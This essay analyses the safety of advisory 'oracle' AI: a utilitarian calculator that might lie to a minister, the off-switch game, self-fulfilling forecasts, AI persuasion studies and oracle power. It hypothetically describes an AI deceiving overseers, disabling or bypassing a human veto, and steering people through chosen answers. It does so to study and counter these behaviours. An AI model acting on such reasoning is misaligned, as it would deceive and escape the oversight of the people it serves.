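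The minister could also ask for the whole ranking instead of a single recommendation. Suppose one minister in ten still adopts A after seeing the true figures, and 80% of the others choose B, the second-ranked option. The expected total is then 56.8, slightly more than the lie would produce. The machine's reason to lie came partly from the assumption that a minister who rejects A will not consider B. But a ranking contains more figures the machine could falsify, and it would falsify them if fewer than about 78% of those who rejected A went on to choose B.

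### The debate about secret morality

Philosophers debated this kind of lie long before anyone proposed an Oracle AI. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that it may be right to "do and privately recommend" what "it would not be right to advocate openly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains his reasoning using his example of lying. A few lies may do more good than harm, but if everyone accepted this, people would lose their reluctance to lie and would do it far too often. Sidgwick concluded that utilitarians should keep some of their views secret, including the view that secrecy can make an act right. The philosopher David Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

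Sidgwick's position is usually called esoteric morality. Its best-known recent defenders are Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of their paper *Secrecy in consequentialism*. One of their examples closely resembles the minister's choice. A consequentialist may believe that well-off people should give the poor everything they can spare. If most people would respond to that demand by giving nothing, the consequentialist should publicly recommend giving 10% of income, which would raise more money. But if a friend who could meet the higher standard asks privately, the consequentialist should recommend giving much more. The higher standard corresponds to policy A and the 10% standard to policy B.

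A machine could have millions of private conversations, far more than a human adviser, and could give each person whichever answer would have the best effects. Two ministers with the same budget and the same malaria figures might get different recommendations because one of them was more stubborn.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer consider a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient during an operation that would otherwise have succeeded, and use the organs to save four others. They hold that this would be right if the secret were perfectly safe and the surgeon would never be tempted to repeat it in riskier circumstances. They add that real surgeons can't know these things, so nobody should recommend the act, even in private. The condition of perfect secrecy protects patients from human surgeons, but less so from a machine whose calculations nobody can read.

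Listeners who know that an adviser holds this view can't easily tell what to believe. The blog post *Singer and the Noble Lie* suggests that Singer settled on the 10% target because the real implications of utilitarianism put people off. Singer had openly given a similar reason in *One World* (2002): if advocating a very demanding morality has worse results, we ought to advocate a less demanding one (the passage appears in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*). A minister who knows that the calculator is a maximiser has the same problem. "B is best" could mean that B is best, or that A is best but the calculator predicts that the minister would refuse it.

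Suspicion would not necessarily make the machine honest. If the minister still had a 0.1 chance of following advice to adopt A, recommending B would do more good as long as the minister had more than a 0.2 chance of following that recommendation.

### Objections to secrecy

The American philosopher John Rawls held that principles of justice must work even when everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. He also wanted citizens to be able to check whether others were complying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this was part of the case against distributing welfare itself, which nobody can measure accurately. A utilitarian calculator's readers would have the same difficulty. If the machine changed A's total from 100 to 50, the ministry would have no independent measurement to check it against.

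The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to this part of Rawls's view by arguing that justice often needs only a good-faith effort. In wartime Britain, people expected everyone to "do his bit", though nobody could say exactly how much that was. Cohen's reply is fair where people have grounds to assume good faith, but the ministry has reason to doubt the good faith of a maximising machine.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the rule of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede much of the criticism. Administrators who discuss policy only among themselves can't learn from the people they govern, and they easily convince themselves that whatever suits the empire is best. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, also traces esoteric morality to a gap between impartial theory and the dispositions that make up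 moral character. Someone brought up to hate lying will find it hard to lie for the general good, but a machine need not have that aversion.

Bernard Gert defined morality as a public system. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply to him and to Rawls that a definition can't settle whether it can be right to do in secret what would be wrong in the open, because that is a moral question. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, grants this reply and looks for a better objection. A moral theory also implies that certain people should bear certain burdens. Cholbi argues that whether a burden is justified depends heavily on what the person who bears it could accept from their own point of view, so nobody can justify it in secret. If the southern districts go without nets because the machine gave a false reason, the people there have never had the chance to consider the real one.

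Brad Hooker, who thinks people should follow the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them, imagines a case that applies well to a superhuman calculator. A million people can follow only very simple rules, but one genius could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker thinks the genius should follow the simple rules too, unless that would lead to disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this exception allows secrecy again, since preventing a disaster may require a lie. They also point out that, for Hooker, a single person's death can count as a disaster. If so, a machine advising a health ministry could invoke the exception almost every day.

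De Lazari-Radek and Singer still think consequentialists should usually favour openness, and give five reasons:

- a shared moral code builds trust;
- open discussion exposes mistakes;
- elites tend to look after themselves;
- teachers can't pass on a secret morality to every child;
- people prefer not to be deceived.

The last reason depends on what the machine counts as wellbeing. If only pleasure and pain count, a lie that nobody discovers does the deceived person no harm, but if satisfied preferences count too, it harms anyone who prefers not to be deceived. Suppose a million citizens each lose 0.0001 units when a machine deceives their government. The total loss is 100 units, far more than the 28 that the lie about B would gain. A calculator that counts preferences would therefore be honest more often, but it would still lie for a large enough gain.

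The objections from Rawls, Williams and Cholbi give people reasons not to build or rely on a maximising machine. They would not change the answer of a machine that already existed and gave no weight to publicity.

### Steering with yes and no

Conversation gives a machine many ways to influence people. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played an oracle and surprisingly often persuaded another to release it. Limiting the machine to "yes" and "no" would rule out eloquence, but the machine could still choose its answers by their effects and deceive the minister who asks, "Is A better than B?"

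A series of questions gives the machine more influence than a single question does. Suppose a ministry asks ten yes-or-no questions over a year and acts on each answer. The machine can choose among 1,024 sequences of answers, each of which may lead to a different result, and pick the one whose result it values most. It might answer truthfully for months so that people come to trust it, and lie only when an important decision comes up. Users could even extract a complete plan from it by asking whether the first digit of the plan, written in binary, is 1, and then asking the same about each later digit.

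A sensible ministry would not ask for a plan digit by digit. It could also write all ten questions in advance and wait for the last answer before reacting to any of them, so that no answer could influence the next question. These precautions reduce the number of results the machine can bring about. The machine can also only steer people towards things they would be willing to do in response to some set of answers. If all ten questions are about where to send bed nets, the worst outcome is probably a bad distribution of nets. But people ask questions in order to act on the answers, so the machine will still have some influence.

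Armstrong and O'Rourke guarded against dangerous combinations of answers by giving the oracle a reward that depends only on its next answer. This suits a machine that aims at accuracy but not one that aims at total wellbeing, because nearly all the wellbeing at stake comes after the next answer. Designers could build a machine that counted only the next hour's wellbeing, but it would be useless for planning a malaria campaign.

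### The off-switch game

A veto protects people only if the machine leaves it in place. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine would have reason to accept a veto. In their game, a robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or describe the plan to a human and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The plan is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know U.

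If the human is a perfect judge, waiting never does worse than the alternatives:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value, or the average weighted by probability. The left side is the value of waiting for a perfect judge, who lets every good plan through and stops every bad one. The right side is the value of the best the robot can do by itself, which is to act if the plan looks good on average and switch off otherwise.

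Suppose a robot calculates that a plan to reorganise rural clinics has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the judge would stop the plan if it were harmful. The robot gains 6 by leaving its off switch alone, even though the plan is probably good.

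Now suppose the judge makes the wrong decision at a rate of q, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.2 × q × 30 = 8 − 14q

If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 6.6. Once the error rate q exceeds about 0.43, waiting is worth less than 2, and the robot does better to ignore the judge.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows a plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable judge. If β is 10, the human wrongly blocks the good version of the clinic plan about 27% of the time but allows the harmful version only about 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.6, so even a fairly unreliable human can be worth consulting.

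In some cases a machine should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler cannot judge whether something has gone wrong, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. A superhuman calculator might similarly conclude that ministers cannot judge its decisions well enough to veto them.

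The robot's willingness to wait depends on how unsure it is that the plan is good. The example below uses the clinic plan again, with the same payoffs but different levels of confidence.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 25% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
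| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain which action is best gains nothing by waiting for approval, even from a perfect judge, and loses something if the judge ever makes a mistake. A calculator certain of both total utilitarianism and its own estimate would be in this position. Better forecasts would also make an ordinary calculator more certain, so it would have less use for human approval as it improved.

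Designers can't solve this just by making the machine very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt makes it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too uncertain always has reason to wait but is too inefficient to be useful.

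The result depends on the robot having the same goal as the human. A utilitarian calculator aims for the largest total wellbeing, and a human veto may be weak evidence of whether a plan serves that goal. For robots whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for the human's approval can be the best choice only if the human does not, on average, become less likely to approve a plan as it gets better. People would probably not meet this condition if the plan were to transfer resources to super-beneficiaries, because a larger transfer would raise the machine's total but make people refuse more firmly. A machine that aimed at that total would have reason to bypass them.

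Two other assumptions matter. The first is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. A calculator could learn a great deal about wellbeing from health records and surveys. The second assumption is that the robot describes its plan truthfully before it waits. A maximising machine might leave the veto intact but lie about the options. In the first example, the minister is free to reject B but never hears that A would do more good.

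### Changing what the machine aims at

One response is to build a reporting machine that aims only to answer correctly. It would name A, with no reason to hide it for the sake of total wellbeing. A veto wouldn't lower its score, which wouldn't depend on whether anyone adopted the policy. But rewarding accuracy can cause a different problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that an oracle scored on its predictions has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

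Even if the calculator reports truthfully, the people who read its report might lie about it. A utilitarian official who saw that A scored 100 and B scored 60, and knew that parliament would reject A, would have the same reason as a maximising machine to announce that B was best. Sidgwick had this situation in mind. A dishonest official is easier to deal with than a dishonest machine, because members of parliament can ask to see the original report.

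Another response is to keep the utilitarian goal but forbid lying, a rule that utilitarians can support. Hooker, in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, notes that the utilitarians de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that rules should guide people's decisions and make up public morality. One reason is that people who allow themselves exceptions tend to favour themselves and to miscalculate. A very capable machine might do neither, but another reason for rules would still apply to it. The philosopher Adrian Piper has pointed out that even perfect utilitarians would find it hard to cooperate if each kept promises only when a calculation favoured doing so, because nobody could predict what the others would do.

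Designers could therefore have good utilitarian grounds for building a machine that never lies, even if honesty loses 28 units in a case like the minister's. The machine would have to follow this rule whatever it calculated, because if it treated honesty only as a useful habit, it would lie whenever it was confident that lying would do more good.

The rule would also have to cover true statements that mislead. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite a Catholic handbook of medical ethics on what to tell a feverish patient whom the truth might alarm. A nurse may say that the patient's temperature is normal today, while silently adding "for someone in your condition". A calculator could similarly mislead the minister by describing every hospital that A would close and every country where B had succeeded. Each sentence would be true, but the minister would still end up believing that B was better. To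 prevent this, engineers would have to define honesty by what readers end up believing.

Research on language models gives some idea of how dependable trained honesty is. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models were more honest when they reasoned before answering, and more so when they reasoned for longer. The proposed explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so further reasoning tends to lead models away from them. This is encouraging, because more reasoning could also have helped the models find situations in which lying would be advantageous. But the paper also warns that models can imitate moral deliberation without being good at it.

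*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that models show structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them. A model that chooses honesty in a questionnaire may therefore choose differently during a long task.

These findings do not show whether a model would lie about which policy is best if it expected the lie to increase wellbeing. Researchers could test this by telling a model what each of the minister's three policies would produce and how likely the minister was to follow each recommendation, then asking which policy was best. A model reporting the best policy would name A every time, while one maximising expected wellbeing would name B unless the chance of the minister accepting A was above 0.45.

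A third response is to make the machine unsure whether total utilitarianism is true. It could then treat a human refusal as evidence about morality, much as the robot in the off-switch game treats a refusal as evidence about U. This works only if the machine thinks people are reasonably good judges of right and wrong. Metzinger's imaginary superintelligence believed that evolution had biased people towards existing, so it would have attributed their refusal to that bias. The machine's doubt about utilitarianism would also fade if it came to think it had settled the question.

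Moral uncertainty might not stop the lie about B either. Suppose the machine is 90% confident in total utilitarianism and 10% confident in a theory on which lying is wrong. Under total utilitarianism the lie gains 28 units, or 25.2 after weighting by confidence. Honesty would have the higher expected value only if the lie lost more than 252 units under the second theory, measured on the same scale.

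In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had instead tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this produced, at best, a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a machine has no reason to resist a human veto or to preserve it.

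## Could honest answers still take control away from people?

Even if the machine gives only honest answers and people keep every veto, its answers could still control what people do. A forecast can bring about the event it describes, and a good argument can change the values of the people who are supposed to judge it. People may be unable to check the advice. The advice may also help the machine's owner so much that everyone else loses influence.

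### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how likely a bank is to suffer a run, and publishes the answer. If the published risk is 0.5 or more, enough depositors panic that the probability of a run is 0.9. If it is lower, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the probability is 0.1. The oracle can therefore truthfully announce either 0.9 or 0.1, and its choice decides whether the bank is likely to survive.

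Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that affects the outcome. Let f(p) be the probability of the event once someone has announced p. An announcement is accurate if:

f(p) = p

A number that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. The bank has fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9, but 0.3 is not one, because announcing 0.3 leads to a risk of 0.1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar bank with a third fixed point at 0.6.

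Rewarding an oracle for accuracy may make it prefer some fixed points to others. Under the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, an accurate announcement of p earns p² + (1 − p)² on average. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 therefore earns 0.82, but announcing 0.6 earns only 0.52. If a panic would raise the risk to 0.95 instead of 0.9, announcing 0.95 would earn 0.905, so the oracle would announce a run and thereby cause one. It would do this only because nearly certain events are easier to predict.

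The same reward can even favor an inaccurate answer. Suppose that another bank's risk is 0.3 if the oracle announces 0.3, and that any change in the announcement moves the true risk by a quarter as much. Announcing 0.3 gives a reward of 0.58. Announcing 0.2 lowers the true risk to 0.275 and gives a reward of 0.59, so the oracle gets a higher reward by understating the risk. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule.

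For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring answer as close to the truth as designers like, provided that announcing the answer has only a limited effect on events. These rules are impractical because the stakes have to vary enormously with the probability. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate answers. Even where the rules work, the oracle still scores best by choosing either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so a better scoring rule would make it accurate but wouldn't stop it from deciding the bank's fate.

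One remedy is to take the choice between fixed points away from the oracle. It could start with a number, predict what would happen if it announced that number, use the result as the next number, and repeat until the number stops changing. It would reach 0.1 if it started from 0.3, and 0.9 if it started from 0.7. The starting point would then determine the answer, rather than the machine's goals, although somebody would have to pick it. A counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads, would not choose between fixed points either. But if the bank's risk with no announcement were 0.5, it would report 0.5, and publishing that figure would start the bank run.

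Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the danger is in letting an oracle choose among self-fulfilling answers. Influence alone is not the problem, since people consult oracles in order to act on what they hear. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range, using a rule that people set beforehand. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the risk if the oracle gives no answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank's risk is 0.2 with no answer and the fixed point is 0.1, the oracle reports "0.1 to 0.2".

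Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version, which must include every fixed point. For the bank, that gives "0.1 to 0.9". The narrow range would keep depositors calm but leave out the possibility of a self-sustaining panic. The wide range is more complete, though it gives depositors very little information and might frighten them. Neither rule leaves the oracle anything to decide, but the people who choose between the rules are making a decision about the bank.

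Bengio and colleagues would let the program around their predictor choose among fixed points, using written criteria that auditors can inspect. One criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted harm. In the bank example, this means announcing 0.1, and few people would object.

When a utilitarian calculator's forecasts affect what people do, it can have more than one honest answer, and choosing between them is not obviously harmless. Suppose bed nets protect a district only if most households hang them up, and households do so only if they expect the campaign to work. If the calculator forecasts 90 units of wellbeing from nets, families use them and the campaign produces 90. If it forecasts 20, most families leave the nets unused and the campaign produces 20. A hospital would produce 60 in either case, so "nets first" and "hospital first" are both honest rankings. A rule that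 picked the honest answer with the best results would pick nets, which seems right here. But the calculator would then be acting on total utilitarianism whenever it had more than one honest answer, and people had limited it to advice to stop it from acting.

Another remedy is to use several advisers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers someone who asks what would happen under each option and then picks one. Suppose a minister can fund a programme with a 50% chance of success or one with a 25% chance. A forecaster can be scored only on the programme the minister funds. The second programme is more predictable because it will probably fail, so the forecaster gains by claiming the first has only a 20% chance, which leads the minister to fund the worse programme.

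Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each on its accuracy minus the other's. Steering the minister towards the predictable programme would raise both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster would gain. Hudson proved that with suitable decision rules the minister ends up with the best option, assuming both forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, training on this score removed manipulative behaviour the forecasters had already learned.

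This suits a minister with a list of options better than it suits a regulator, because depositors make their own decisions. The regulator could still ask how likely a run is if depositors panic and if they stay calm. The answers would be 0.9 and 0.1, and a human would then have to decide what to tell the public.

### Arguments that change the judge

Conversation about a moral question can change people's values as well as their expectations. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, shifted people's judgments. Their follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that the advice influenced people even when it came without an argument. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about 32% of participants reversed their judgment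 on diverting a trolley after a language model argued against it, and about 37% did so on the footbridge version.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closest to testing a utilitarian advisor's influence. They instructed one chatbot to reason as a utilitarian and another to reason from moral rules, and had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Two weeks later, the people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot still had utilitarian inclinations 0.73 standard deviations stronger than the other group's. In a second experiment with 274 people, the utilitarian chatbot raised these inclinations by 0.67 standard deviations compared with people who had answered alone.

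The participants in the first experiment judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The change also seems not to have extended far beyond the dilemmas. In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked people about 11 policies, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. Stronger utilitarian inclinations did not significantly alter support for any of them. The rule-based chatbot had more effect, making people less willing to support new policies. Lyu and colleagues had expected this difference, because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

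A smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), had 53 people discuss some moral scenarios with a chatbot that was trying to change their judgments and other scenarios with a chatbot that was not. Only the first chatbot changed their judgments, and the change was even larger two weeks later. Participants did not notice that it was trying to persuade them.

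If these effects carry over to work, officials who consult a utilitarian calculator every day could gradually start to judge its recommendations by the calculator's own standard. They would still have their veto but see less and less reason to use it. This could happen even if they read every recommendation carefully, so it differs from the risk that busy officials approve advice out of routine.

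In a much larger study of political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour too. In informal role-plays, people have even agreed to release someone playing an AI.

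The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so an honest oracle would have to give up some persuasiveness. It is unclear how much it would keep, because it could still choose which true things to mention. Limiting it to short written answers would reduce its influence only somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message still had about two thirds of a conversation's effect.

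People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot platform, recruited 3,160 American voters to use it, and divided them into groups after four weeks. For one group, the chatbot looked for natural openings over eight weeks to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

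| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth campaign failed largely because basic income seldom came up. Four in ten people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage one. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy.

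The open conversation is the better comparison for an oracle, though, because a minister who asks where to send bed nets has raised the subject and wants an answer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had told their chatbot to argue against the user, whereas an honest oracle has no instruction to persuade anyone. But a calculator that always reasons as a utilitarian still pushes users in a consistent direction, as Lyu and colleagues' chatbot did.

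A ministry could have its staff write down their own judgment before they read the machine's. This would leave a record of how often the machine changed their minds and in which direction, though it would not prevent persuasion. The ministry could also consult two advisers with opposed moral theories. No one in Lyu and colleagues' study talked to both chatbots, so the results don't show whether the two influences would cancel out or whether the more eloquent adviser would have more influence.

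### Advice that nobody can check

An honest oracle is of limited use to people who cannot tell it from a dishonest one. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this difficulty with chess. A player would receive advice from a computer far stronger than both the player and the opponent. A random draw would determine whether the advice was meant to make the player win or lose. The player would know the odds of the draw but not its result.

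A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obviously terrible ones. If the best move looks bizarre, a friendly adviser might have to recommend a weaker one whose point the player can see. It also can't prove its loyalty by anything it says, since a hostile adviser could say the same.

Miller and colleagues suggested training a computer player along with both kinds of adviser, then finding out how probable it must be that an adviser is friendly before the player listens to it. They would regard a threshold of 40% as a worse sign for oracle safety than one of 20%. To see whether the advice made any difference, they could require the player to choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to one the adviser had suggested.

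Doubtful advice can be worth following. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and the adviser, who knows which, has a 20% chance of being friendly. A player who follows the advice wins 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a guess. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position has a similar reason to listen, and so might a government facing an epidemic it can't stop. People may therefore be most willing to obey an oracle they distrust when the stakes are highest.

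Moral advice is harder to check than chess advice. A chess game is usually over within hours, everyone agrees on who won, and a player can test an adviser over a thousand games. A ministry that counts malaria cases can test an adviser's forecasts, but it can't test how the adviser weighs severe cases against mild ones. A hostile adviser could therefore do great harm by changing the weights slightly, and the change would look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

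A moral adviser might change the values people use to judge its advice, whereas a chess adviser can't convince players that they would rather be checkmated. If a year of the moral adviser's advice makes officials more utilitarian, they will approve more of its past utilitarian recommendations and take this as evidence that it advised them well.

People might be unable to understand even a perfectly loyal adviser. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story through several of these humans' memoirs. In one memoir, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, although some ants still can't escape a predator they know about. When a fungus spreads through the colonies, the humans understand it but cannot explain infectious disease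 to the ants, who are helpless.

Conitzer uses the story to argue that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to obey. It would probably have options that no human had thought of, and human concepts would fit those options badly. In another memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood spaceflight and modern physics. Conitzer remarks that the council might decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but this would reflect the council's own idea of what is good for ants more than anything the ants wanted. People who built a utilitarian calculator would be choosing a similar formula in advance, without knowing what kinds of options it would have to rank.

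The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap. Unlike ants, people have language and can study a subject for years, with the machine's help. Conitzer finds this reply fairly plausible but doubts that anyone can be confident of it, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. The reply is strongest for problems like malaria, where an official with enough time could follow each step, and weaker for the very long-term questions that matter most under total utilitarianism.

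People could follow only the advice they understand, and Miller and colleagues thought that comprehensibility might be the key to using oracles safely. This policy would keep decisions under human control, but people would lose the most valuable advice, as the ants did with the fungus.

Miller and colleagues also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile adviser debate in front of the player. Someone who could not find a flaw in a plan alone may still recognise it when a rival adviser points it out. Debate works better for forecasts than for weights, because two advisers who disagree about how bad a severe case is may both be consistent. Agreement between advisers is reassuring only if they are independent. If each is wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred when their errors are unrelated, but they could both be wrong as often as one time in ten if they learned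 the same mistake from the same texts.

If an oracle lists the claims behind its answer, as Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to do, a ministry can ask different experts to check different claims. Their training method would also penalise lists that do not support the conclusion. But people followed ChatGPT's moral advice even when it gave no argument, so publishing the reasoning does not ensure that anyone will examine it.

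### Power for whoever asks

Even when an oracle answers honestly and clearly, its answers go to a particular person. A minister could ask which districts would protest least if their clinics closed, or which wording would win a referendum. Truthful answers would give the minister an advantage over the citizens the minister is supposed to serve. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety argument does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm.

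Owners can also get the answer they want by controlling the question. Suppose a minister dislikes policy A, which would produce the most wellbeing, and asks the calculator to compare only B and C. It correctly answers that B is better. The minister can then truthfully announce that the calculator ranked B first. If the ministry had to publish its questions, anyone could ask why A was missing.

Publishing the answers is more complicated, because opponents can read them too. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an oracle whose goal is to help a defender without helping an attacker. In one of their examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each side searches one of them. If both find it, they share it. Without advice, each side gets half the treasure on average. If the oracle tells only the defender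 where to look, the defender gets three quarters on average. If it tells everyone, both go to the right place and each gets half, so the defender does no better than without advice.

Their main theorem concerns contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side may have enough computing power to find its own best strategy. Mattsson and colleagues proved that an oracle cannot have all three of these properties:

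- its advice always lets the defender work out the best defence;
- its advice sometimes leaves the attacker unable to work out the best attack;
- it gives the same advice to both sides, because it can't tell them apart.

Knowing either side's best strategy makes the other's much easier to calculate. An attacker who reads the advice and has at least as much computing power as the defender can work out the best defence and then the best attack.

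The theorem assumes a pure contest and perfect advice, so it does not apply to most of a health ministry's work. A ministry fighting malaria has no opponent who could use its forecasts, and publishing a plan for distributing nets does not help anyone spread the disease. The theorem applies more directly to questions about weapons, computer security or an election.

An oracle can sometimes do better by publishing only part of what it knows. Another of Mattsson and colleagues' examples has four equally likely situations. Publishing the truth helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two. If the oracle reveals everything, the defender averages one half, the same as with no advice. If it publishes the truth only in the two situations where that helps the defender, and does not distinguish between the other two, the defender averages three quarters.

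But an oracle's silence can also reveal information. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker can't tell which. Without an oracle, the attacker risks only a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. A helpful oracle would prove the defender's strength whenever it could, which would prevent any attack and raise the payoff to 3. The attacker would then take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack, leaving the defender with a payoff of −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the oracle is honest and acts to help the defender. A regulator whose oracle certified sound banks could face the same problem, since depositors might flee any bank it didn't certify. The regulator could avoid this by committing beforehand to certify no banks.

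Mattsson and colleagues consider giving advice only to users who pass a check, as AI companies already do with some of their most capable models. The oracle could also ask questions that an honest user could easily answer. An attacker might still pose as a defender for as long as the advice was worth the effort. Screening also gives power to whoever decides which users pass, and Mattsson and colleagues note that access to an oracle is itself a powerful resource.

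In the treasure example, an owner who alone can consult the oracle gets three quarters of the treasure. If everyone else gets the same advice, the owner's share falls back to half. Public access is a drawback when the other side is an attacker, but it helps protect a parliament or an electorate from the oracle's owner. A legislature could therefore insist that opposition parties have the same access to the ministry's calculator as the minister, including the right to ask about policy A.

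Publishing a forecast can also make it come true. If the evening news reported that a bank had a 50% risk of failing, the report could cause a run on the bank, though the same estimate may do no harm if kept private. In such cases, the regulator could publish the question but withhold the answer until the danger had passed. A committee from several parties could read the answer in the meantime, if the public trusted its members not to move their own money.

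## Would people keep the machine to advice once it proved useful?

People who limited a calculator to advice would have to keep restricting it, and each good recommendation would give them a reason to let it do more. Andersen wrote in *Omens*, a 2013 essay for the magazine Aeon, that no rational community would put an AI in charge of its civilisation and few would build a genie, but that someone might one day think it safe to build a machine that only answered questions.

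Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described to Andersen a hypothetical oracle whose goal is to have people press its reward button as often as possible. It begins by answering well and even adds safety features to its designs that nobody had thought of, so people consult it more and tell it more about the world. Eventually they ask it to cure a rare disease, and it gives them a gene sequence that turns out to build a tiny factory under its control. Only the last step requires a hidden aim, since good answers could make people rely more and more on an honest oracle too.

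Thirteen years later no country has put an AI in charge, but companies have built something like a genie. A programmer tells a coding agent to add a feature, and the agent edits the files, runs the tests and waits for the next command. Although Andersen had a far more powerful machine in mind, one that could invent new technologies on request, companies began selling these agents almost as soon as the agents worked.

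Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. People who use Anthropic's coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The research group Epoch AI says the jump in AI companies' revenue in 2026 could be read as a sign that coding agents had passed a critical threshold in late 2025.

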